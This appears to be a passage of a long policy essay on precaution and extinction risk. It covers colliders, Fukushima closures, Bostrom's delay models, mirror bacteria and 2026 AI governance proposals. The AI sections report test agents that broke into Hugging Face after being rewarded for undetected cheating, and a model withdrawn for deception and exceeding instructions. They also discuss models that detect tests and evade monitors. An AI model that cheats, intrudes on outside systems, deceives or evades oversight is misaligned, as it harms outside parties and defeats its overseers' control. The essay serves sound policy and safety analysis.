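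The pause delayed some research, but it is hard to say how much was lost, because that depends on what biologists would have discovered in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that it delayed by a full year advances that now save 100,000 lives a year. About 4 billion people were alive in 1975, so the expected deaths from that delay would have equaled those from a 1 in 40,000 chance of killing everyone. Biologists had no way to tell whether the risk was above or below that figure. But they could find out more by starting with weak organisms in secure laboratories, and they might have been able to contain an escape, whereas neither option exists for vacuum decay.

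### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

An earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Within fourteen months, the country had stopped all nuclear power production. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated the resulting deaths and concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

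Neidell and colleagues used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. Regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so their prices rose by different amounts. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices increased by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by only 15 percent in Chugoku, where reactors had supplied 3 percent of the electricity. Any change in residential prices needed government approval, which was based on the companies' costs, so the economists could treat the increases as independent of demand.

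The economists first found that a 10 percent rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3 percent, after a delay of a month or two. Next, they estimated that an hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.028 percent compared with an hour at 15 to 19 degrees Celsius, mostly through heart and circulatory disease. Finally, they found that hours below freezing were more dangerous when electricity was expensive. They found no significant effect of price at milder temperatures, which is what one would expect if people were dying because they had turned down the heating.

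On these estimates, higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014. The cities contain 28 percent of Japan's population, and scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. By comparison, the evacuation after the accident caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. No deaths had been directly attributed to radiation, though one projection put the eventual toll at 130.

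The conclusion that the closures killed more people than the accident depends on this scaling. Deaths from the evacuation and projected deaths from radiation total 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the cities. To get the national figure, Neidell and colleagues had to assume that people elsewhere faced similar temperatures and responded the same way to cold and prices. They also attributed the whole price increase to the closures, but prices rose by 14 percent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Expensive oil probably explains part of the rise. On the other hand, they left out deaths from air pollution from fossil fuels, which could be considerable. Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, estimated that the two countries could have prevented 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels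 instead of nuclear power.

The economists later published their paper in the *Journal of Health Economics* under a new title, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021). In the new abstract, they still reported that higher prices had increased deaths in very cold weather, but they no longer compared those deaths with the toll of the accident.

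The comparison was in any case the wrong one for judging the closures, which could prevent only future accidents, not the deaths and evacuation that had already happened. If another accident would have killed about 1,360 people, the closures saved lives overall only if they prevented more than three such accidents in four years, which seems very unlikely. But if the worst possible accident would have killed a million people, the closures needed to remove only about a 1 in 220 chance of it over the same period to save lives on average.

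Precautions can kill people, and these deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which deaths higher prices caused. But a precaution that causes 4,500 deaths may still be worth taking against extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved equals the number lost if the precaution removes an extinction risk of about 1 in 1.8 million.

### How much delay an extinction risk is worth

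Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the largest estimate of the losses from delay by considering what people could do with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives. If the stars instead powered computers running simulated minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives per second.

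Bostrom nevertheless concluded that for total utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being and count possible future people equally, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

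To see where this figure could come from, suppose that humanity's future will last *T* years and that every year is equally valuable. A delay of *D* years then loses a fraction *D*/*T* of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by *r* gains a fraction *r*. The two are equal when

*D* = *rT*.

If *T* is 1 billion years and *r* is 1 percent, *D* is 10 million years. If *r* is 1 in 10,000, *D* is 100,000 years, so a total utilitarian should accept a delay of up to that length to remove the risk. The acceptable delay is even longer if the future will last for more than a billion years.

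The calculation assumes that humanity will be just as likely to survive if it waits. But the research may protect people from some other danger, as critics of precaution claim. If it would remove a yearly extinction risk of *b*, each year of delay costs an additional *b*, and the break-even delay becomes roughly

*D* = *r* / (1/*T* + *b*).

If the research would protect humanity from an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year, the top of Kent's range for asteroids, the longest delay worth accepting to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk falls from 100,000 years to about 9,000. If the research would remove a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, the longest acceptable delay falls to five weeks. Total utilitarians who want to hurry therefore need to show that the research would soon reduce a large extinction risk. They cannot strengthen their case by citing the number of lives that could one day fill the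 galaxies, because that number makes extinction and delay worse in the same proportion.

### If only people now alive count

Some people think we have duties to those who exist, or who will exist anyway, but no duty to bring more people into existence. On this *person-affecting* view, human extinction is bad because of what it does to people, not because it prevents future lives. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive. He put this in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing extinction risk would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If a risky technology might also greatly extend the lives of people now alive, developing it quickly would matter much more, because some of them will die before it is ready.

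More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applied this view to AI systems far more capable than people. He supposed that such systems could cure ageing, so that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live another 1,400 years, instead of the 40 years they can expect now. If launching the technology carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

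(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits are very permissive, and they depend on averaging. Bostrom notes that *x* could also be the expected share of people who die. The inequality would then favour a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity, provided the survivors lived another 1,400 years. Few people would think that justified the launch. Bostrom does not offer the inequality as a guide to policy, and he goes on to models that add discounting, the declining value of extra years, and differences between those who would gain and those who would lose.

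One of those models asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch, 1 in 40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *s*, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*s*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

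or immediately if this is negative. Suppose that safety work reduces the risk by 20 percent a year. The best delay is about seven years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and three years if it starts at 20 percent. At 5 percent there should be no delay. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000, waiting pays only if safety work halves it about every day.

The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. It implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The model's total is higher because he gives people of every age the same chance of dying, although most deaths occur among the old. With the actual rate, the model would count fewer deaths from waiting, but if the risk were 1 in 10,000, waiting would still be worthwhile only if that risk halved every few days.

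A simpler comparison gives a similar answer. If a technology would prevent nearly all deaths, delaying it by five days would lead to more deaths than the 820,000 expected from a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction. The table gives the break-even delay for several kinds of research, assuming the delay eliminates the extinction risk.

| Who counts, and what the research would do | To remove a 1 in 10,000 risk | To remove a 1 in 10 million risk |
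|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might ever live; it brings progress forward | 100,000 years | 100 years |
| Everyone who might ever live; it ends an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year | 9,000 years | 9 years |
| Everyone who might ever live; it ends an extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 per year | 5 weeks | 53 minutes |
| People now alive; it saves 100,000 lives a year | 8 years | 3 days |
| People now alive; it ends nearly all deaths | 5 days | 7 minutes |

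The bottom row applies only if the technology is certain to work and would reach everyone at launch. If it had only a 1 in 100 chance of ending nearly all deaths, the row's five days would become about 16 months. The row does not come close to describing a collider, because nobody expects one to save many lives.

The economist Charles Jones has studied similar choices. Bostrom describes how Jones and Robert Hall argued in 2007 that people value extra wealth less and less as they get richer but still value extra years of life highly, so they spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. In 2016 Jones showed that it can be best for a rich society to restrain growth or direct research towards saving lives, depending on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. In 2024 he considered how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.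 The answer again depended heavily on the value of extra wealth, as it did for Growiec and Prettner. But if AI also reduced death rates, people could reasonably accept a much higher total risk.

Jones's results imply that faster growth is a poor reason for a rich society to risk extinction, but that longer lives are a better one. However, in a 2020 model that Bostrom cites, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is now advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing this. If so, faster growth could make long-run survival more likely, even if it increases the danger for a while.

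Bostrom's paper met strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called its support for acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and the model implies that older people have more to gain from an early launch. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague argument for speed even though it declines to recommend a policy. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he did not claim the person-affecting view was correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible one. The result depends heavily on that view, because someone who gives even modest weight to future generations will accept much longer delays than the bottom rows of the table allow.

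### Delay, restriction and prohibition

A pause and a ban have very different consequences, though critics of precaution often treat them as the same thing. Delaying a physics experiment by a year postpones some knowledge and leaves some people without work, but these losses are small if a study during that year could reveal a real danger. The case for delay is weaker if the research would soon save many lives or remove a large danger.

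A *restriction* allows most of a field to continue while forbidding its most dangerous experiments, as biologists did at Asilomar. It gives up less than a general halt and lets people gather the evidence needed to relax it. Japan closed all its reactors, whether or not they faced the same danger from tsunamis as Fukushima. Closing only the most exposed ones would probably have raised electricity prices less.

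Restrictions work badly when people can easily do the forbidden work elsewhere. Stopping a collider is simple because few governments can afford to build one, but a small laboratory can move to a country with weaker rules. Bostrom lists such relocation among the ways a pause on AI could backfire. He also warns that an early pause could make people unwilling to accept a later, more useful one, and that governments could build oppressive systems of control to enforce a pause. In his models, the best time for a short pause is often after developers have built a dangerous system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself.

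A *permanent prohibition* is much harder to defend. Suppose a technology would account for a fraction *f* of everything valuable in humanity's future. Prohibiting it loses *f* for certain, whereas accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction loses 1 in 10,000 of the future on average. Prohibition is therefore better only if *f* is below 1 in 10,000 and no study or restriction could reduce the risk. That may well be true of a single collider, especially if later physicists could learn the same things more safely. It is unlikely to be true of a technology that could cure most diseases or let people settle other planets. Giving up such a technology permanently might itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would survive but lose most of its potential.

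Few bans are permanent in law, because a later government can repeal them. The greater danger may be a temporary pause that never ends. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may also change, and each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. An expiry date would prevent this, but it would also let the experiment go ahead if nobody had done the safety work by then. It would be safer to end the pause when an independent review is complete, and to give a named body the money and the duty to complete it.

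## Mirror life and advanced AI, where nature offers no precedent

Physicists who defended the colliders could point to cosmic rays, which had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Mirror life and advanced AI raise similar fears, but neither has a natural precedent. Nobody has found or made a mirror organism, which would consist entirely of mirror images of the molecules in known life, and nobody has observed an AI system far more capable than people at everything.

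The theory is also weaker than in particle physics. Physicists could at least use the theory of quarks and some measurements to estimate how rarely a collision would make a strangelet. Biologists can't calculate the chance that a new kind of bacterium would spread around the world, nor can computer scientists calculate the chance that a new AI system would escape human control. Both have to argue from plausible mechanisms and partial tests.

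### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't tell what it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

Collingridge wanted people to introduce a technology in small steps, keep its design flexible and learn quickly from minor mistakes, rather than forbid it until its makers prove it safe. His advice resembles Wildavsky's trial and error, and both fail when the first serious mistake leaves no chance to recover.

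Mirror life and AI are at different stages of the dilemma. Biologists described the danger of mirror life when the technology was at least a decade away, so preventing it would still mean giving up fairly little. Companies already sell AI to much of the world, so controlling it would mean giving up a lot, yet experts still disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe.

### The warning about mirror life

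Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists already make individual molecules with the opposite handedness, and some may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would have all of its molecules reversed and would be far harder to make.

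In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that most of them had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a major risk. Some had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them recall in Think Global Health. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four scientists leading a large American research grant for mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. People seldom invent reasons to abandon their own work, so this history is good evidence that the scientists were sincere, though they could still be wrong.

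The immune system recognises an invader largely by the shape of its molecules. Mirror molecules have the wrong shape, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small injuries, and the immune system usually clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it might not clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants might be vulnerable for similar reasons.

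Mirror bacteria might also do unusually well outdoors, because the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them and many predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues therefore cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubt that drugs or resistant crops could stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

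Evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's large molecules at once. The absence of mirror bacteria after billions of years of evolution is therefore not reassuring, because it does not mean that they appeared and did no harm.

### How strong the case against mirror life is

The *Science* paper gives no probability of disaster. To see what a sceptic would have to believe, suppose that a disaster requires a mirror bacterium to grow outside the laboratory, evade immune defences, spread widely and defeat every countermeasure. Someone who gave each condition a 1 in 10 chance and treated them as independent would put the risk at 1 in 10,000. But the conditions are not independent, because several of them would follow from the same reversed handedness. If the first has a 1 in 10 chance and each of the others has an even chance once the earlier ones hold, the risk is 1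 in 80. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

Reversed handedness would also handicap a mirror bacterium, because many nutrients would have the wrong form for it to use. According to KZ24's article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. If so, its reduced ability to infect might partly offset its advantage against the immune system.

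Adamala and colleagues had considered this. They think many environments contain enough usable food, and that a bacterium might not need special means of infection if the immune system failed to clear it. Their reply is plausible, but it rests on experiments with single molecules and knowledge of ordinary bacteria. KZ24 is right that the claim that mirror bacteria would certainly destroy all life is too strong, because nobody has observed how a complete mirror organism behaves.

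Another objection is that scientists could keep the bacteria in a secure laboratory or design them so that they could not live outside one. Adamala and colleagues reply that accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and that a built-in safeguard could fail through evolution or human error. They add that someone else could deliberately remove the safeguards or repeat the work without them. This last point is the strongest part of their case against going ahead cautiously, because it applies even if the first team is careful.

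### What to stop and what to continue

Adamala and colleagues ask governments not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and ask funders not to support it. They also want to prevent the production of certain advanced components that would bring someone close to making a complete organism. These rules would apply "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to make it.

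They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine and research, and would let most work on artificial cells continue. Scientists could also study how mirror molecules affect the immune system and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, without making any. Such studies could weaken or strengthen the case for the ban, which now rests on the 2024 analysis.

The ban is strict, but it gives up little. Adamala and colleagues argue that people can make useful mirror molecules by other means, so few foreseeable benefits require a living mirror bacterium. The case is therefore close to the kind for which Gardiner defended maximin. A critic of the ban would need to name a benefit large enough to matter and show that there was no safer way to get it.

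Later recommendations mostly build on this one. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Mirror Life*, a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing harms as they appear does not apply, because knowledge of how to reproduce a mirror organism could spread quickly once one existed. Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, adds that there would be few reliable early warnings. RAND wants the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China. It considers secrecy impractical and destabilising, since rivals might suspect each other of building a weapon.

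RAND's researchers start from the biologists' assessment of the danger, so their agreement is not an independent argument that mirror life is dangerous. If the biologists have misjudged the immune system, RAND's strategy protects people from a threat that does not exist. That mistake would still be minor compared with failing to protect them from a real one.

According to KZ24, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers also warned in 2026 that mirror cells could spread with catastrophic results. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article in Singapore's The Straits Times, recommends global rules and screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, without restricting useful mirror molecules. Specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss regulation.

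The restraint has held so far. Mint attributes this to five conditions: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, investors had put no money into the dangerous capability, the researchers were few enough to coordinate, no country's position depended on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. But the restraint has lasted only about two years, and biologists probably could not have built a mirror bacterium in that time anyway, so it will be better tested once building one is feasible.

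### A prohibition until scientists agree

Few of those conditions hold for advanced AI. Companies have invested heavily in it, governments see it as a source of national power, and many of its pioneers are still building it. Even so, in October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

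The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, cites human extinction as one reason for the prohibition, along with lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. It would apply only to the most capable systems, so people could still develop other AI tools.

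This is a strong version of the precautionary principle with a condition for lifting the prohibition. But the statement does not specify what would persuade scientists, or who would do the research. If scientists could be convinced only by watching a superintelligent system behave safely, the condition could not be met without breaking the prohibition. If they would accept evidence from weaker systems, they would need a reason to think it still applied to much stronger ones. Biologists face an easier version of this problem, because they can test mirror molecules without making a mirror organism.

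The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the same difficulty for governments as an *evidence dilemma*. Governments may impose rules that prove useless or harmful if they act on incomplete evidence, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that has already arrived. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, with less time between the two stages because AI changes so quickly.

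### Whether any number is warranted

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from negligible to well above 10 percent. Some people in the industry give estimates at the upper end. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (quoted in Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

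The disagreement about AI risk is far larger than the one about colliders. Both sides of the collider debate thought a disaster very unlikely, and physicists wanted to know whether the risk was below one in a million or one in a billion. With AI, people disagree about whether anyone has good grounds for giving a number at all.

The table shows how hard it would be to justify 99.99 percent confidence given such a disagreement. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the true risk is either 10 percent or zero and that the catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion people.

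| Chance that the 10 percent estimate is right | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 percent | 410 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 percent | 82 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 820 |

To be 99.99 percent confident that AI will not cause extinction, a person must be at least 99.9 percent sure that the people who put the risk at 10 percent are wrong, and few disputes among experts are that one-sided.

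In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can work from past frequencies, a tested theory or personal judgement. There are no past extinctions by AI to count and no theory predicts one, so only judgement remains, and nobody can check how good a forecaster is at predicting events of this kind. On their view, nobody can supply the kind of number that the first column of the table requires.

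That is a sound objection to treating 10 percent as a measurement, but a weaker objection to using the table more modestly, to show what a confident person has to believe. It also applies equally to low estimates, so a company that dismisses 10 percent as guesswork cannot then call the risk negligible based on another guess.

A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal adds to the sceptical case. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI, but have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to examine how exactly AI would cause a disaster and what assumptions lie behind any precise figure. They criticise a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much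 industry could not also build more warheads.

The *Breakthrough Journal*'s other main point concerns recent accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) The *Breakthrough Journal* attributes the break-in to ordinary causes: OpenAI's training had rewarded undetected cheating, the tasks were impossible, the agents were poorly isolated and the company had switched off its usual safeguards. It reports no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compares such tests to flights in which pilots push a prototype to its limits.

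This usefully corrects stories about machines with secret ambitions, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is small. A prototype aircraft that crashes kills its crew at worst, whereas these agents had already attacked a company outside the test. Commercial models also have a good record partly because developers withhold some models that do badly in testing, so the public never sees how those would have behaved. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that September after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The cancellation does show that testing can catch some problems before release.

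The *Breakthrough Journal* article also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI, because a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be intolerable even if humanity survived. It favors focusing on people who misuse AI. Many precautions, such as better security and testing, would help against both misuse and extinction. The two approaches differ mainly on whether to ban future systems, since misuse gives little reason for a ban when people can already misuse present systems.

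### What AI might prevent

AI might also protect humanity from other existential risks, for example by helping people develop vaccines faster. Suppose all the other risks together have a probability *x* of ending humanity, and AI would eliminate them but has its own probability *a* of ending humanity. Building it makes survival more likely only if *a* is smaller than *x*. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent would have to put the other risks above 10 percent to think building it improves the odds of survival.

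Natural risks are too small to account for a number that large. At 1 in 100 million per year, the risk from asteroids would take more than 10 million years to add up to 10 percent. The argument therefore depends on dangers that people create, and AI may make some of those worse. *The Straits Times* lists progress in AI among the developments bringing mirror life closer, and KZ24 reports that *The Economist* wants limits on AI systems that could help someone build it.

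The option of delay also weakens the argument. If people could build AI more safely by waiting a few years, they would lose only the protection it would have provided in those years. Bostrom's calculations show that the loss from delay could still be large on some views, particularly for people who would otherwise die of old age, but saving those lives is a different benefit from protecting against extinction.

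Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems and on how governments regulate them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disagrees with people who imagine that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds, like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He writes that developers and governments can make the risk very small, though never zero.

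Amodei is right that a single number for "AI risk" means little unless someone states which systems, safeguards and laws it is based on. But once a company has chosen a system and its safeguards, going ahead carries some risk, and the public still needs a way to judge it. Amodei also has an obvious interest in concluding that companies like his can build AI safely.

### Whether ignorance of the odds is a reason to stop

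Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported a ban on the grounds that superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly. "We shouldn't be playing such games," he said in a statement that Cappelletti quotes. He gave no probability, and his argument doesn't depend on one. He implies that developers should not gamble with everyone's life if they cannot tell whether the gamble is reasonable.

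Cerón Uribe agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that reliable numbers are lacking but draws the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments should not base costly restrictions on unreliable numbers, while Cerón Uribe infers that companies should not base a gamble on them. They disagree about the burden of proof, so better forecasting alone would not settle the matter.

The cautious inference is easy to accept for mirror life because little depends on making mirror bacteria. It needs more support for AI, because if AI could prevent many deaths, stopping would also be a gamble with unknown odds. Ignorance of the risk is a better reason to investigate before each step than to stop, provided that the research can reveal a danger in time. It is also a good argument against proceeding on the grounds that nobody has proved the danger. Whether developers can learn enough depends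 on the evidence they gather before and during training.

### Safety arguments before training

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write a document called a *safety case* before they operate a dangerous system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

On 28 September 2026, after a series of accidents with its agents, OpenAI proposed something similar for training its most advanced models. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The company wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any such training of a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard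 to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The documentation would have to cover how developers train the model not to cheat, confine it so that it cannot reach outside systems, and monitor what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also keep records that nobody can alter and track whether the model can detect that it is being tested. The guidelines apply only to training, not to use of the model by employees or customers.

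Before training, another member of staff would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior managers would then review the case, and each could veto the training. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that training would stop automatically if nobody answered an urgent alarm within a set time. A newly discovered flaw that might undermine the safety case would also trigger plans for a pause.

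These rules deal with several weaknesses in the collider reviews. The dissenting report works like a small red team, and the review starts before the dangerous step instead of after the machine is finished. However, everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI, so Kent's complaint about laboratories that choose their own reviewers still applies. The company also sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

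The three protections, like separate safety arguments, may fail together if their failures share a cause. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a cause, because the model might behave well while developers check its training and also learn to avoid their monitors. Measuring test recognition is therefore one of the most important parts of OpenAI's plan.

The blogger thezvi did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought that carrying out all of it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and acknowledged that its requirements were slowing model releases. This is some evidence that the requirements have an effect, although only the company can see how often a safety case has changed a decision.

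### Proposals at the end of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for rules that would bind the whole industry. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei wants laws that require companies to assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, and that let the government block models it judges unsafe. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing.

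Amodei also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. The waiting period is useful only if 60 days of testing have a reasonable chance of revealing a danger. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

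In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, propose limiting how far AI may surpass people in order to preserve human control. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they warn that even a system that faithfully followed human intentions might be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they can still monitor what a model does. The limits could rise as safeguards improve.

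This resembles raising the energy of a collider a little at a time. It protects people only if warning signs appear before the dangerous level, and it needs a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. A model might therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. InfoCom also notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

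Competition makes common rules more important for AI than for colliders. When OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, it did not know whether its rivals were taking similar care. A company that delays alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027. It could apply one standard to all its members, as Posner wanted his body of experts to do, but the companies it judges would also be its founders.

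### The bills in Congress

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, two progressive members of the US Congress, went much further in September 2026 when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of advanced systems, generally those whose training takes at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

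Unlike the statement of October 2025, the bill does not make its ban on superintelligence depend on what scientists later learn. A future Congress could repeal the ban, but nothing in the ban itself would require anyone to review it. If safe superintelligence turned out to be possible and very valuable, an unconditional ban would be harder to defend than a conditional one.

The definition is also hard to apply. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. If so, the bill would remove tools people rely on because of what later systems might do. The biologists avoided this problem because the line between a useful mirror molecule and a living mirror organism is much easier to draw.

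Safety advocates have made the opposite complaint about developers' own drafts. In October, they said a leaked bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Casar responded to Amodei's November proposals by repeating his call for a ban.

Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill went to committees, and neither has become law. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. But President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI,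 and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring accidents to be reported to Congress. These measures would not prevent a catastrophe by themselves, but they would give outsiders evidence about some of what they now have to take on trust.
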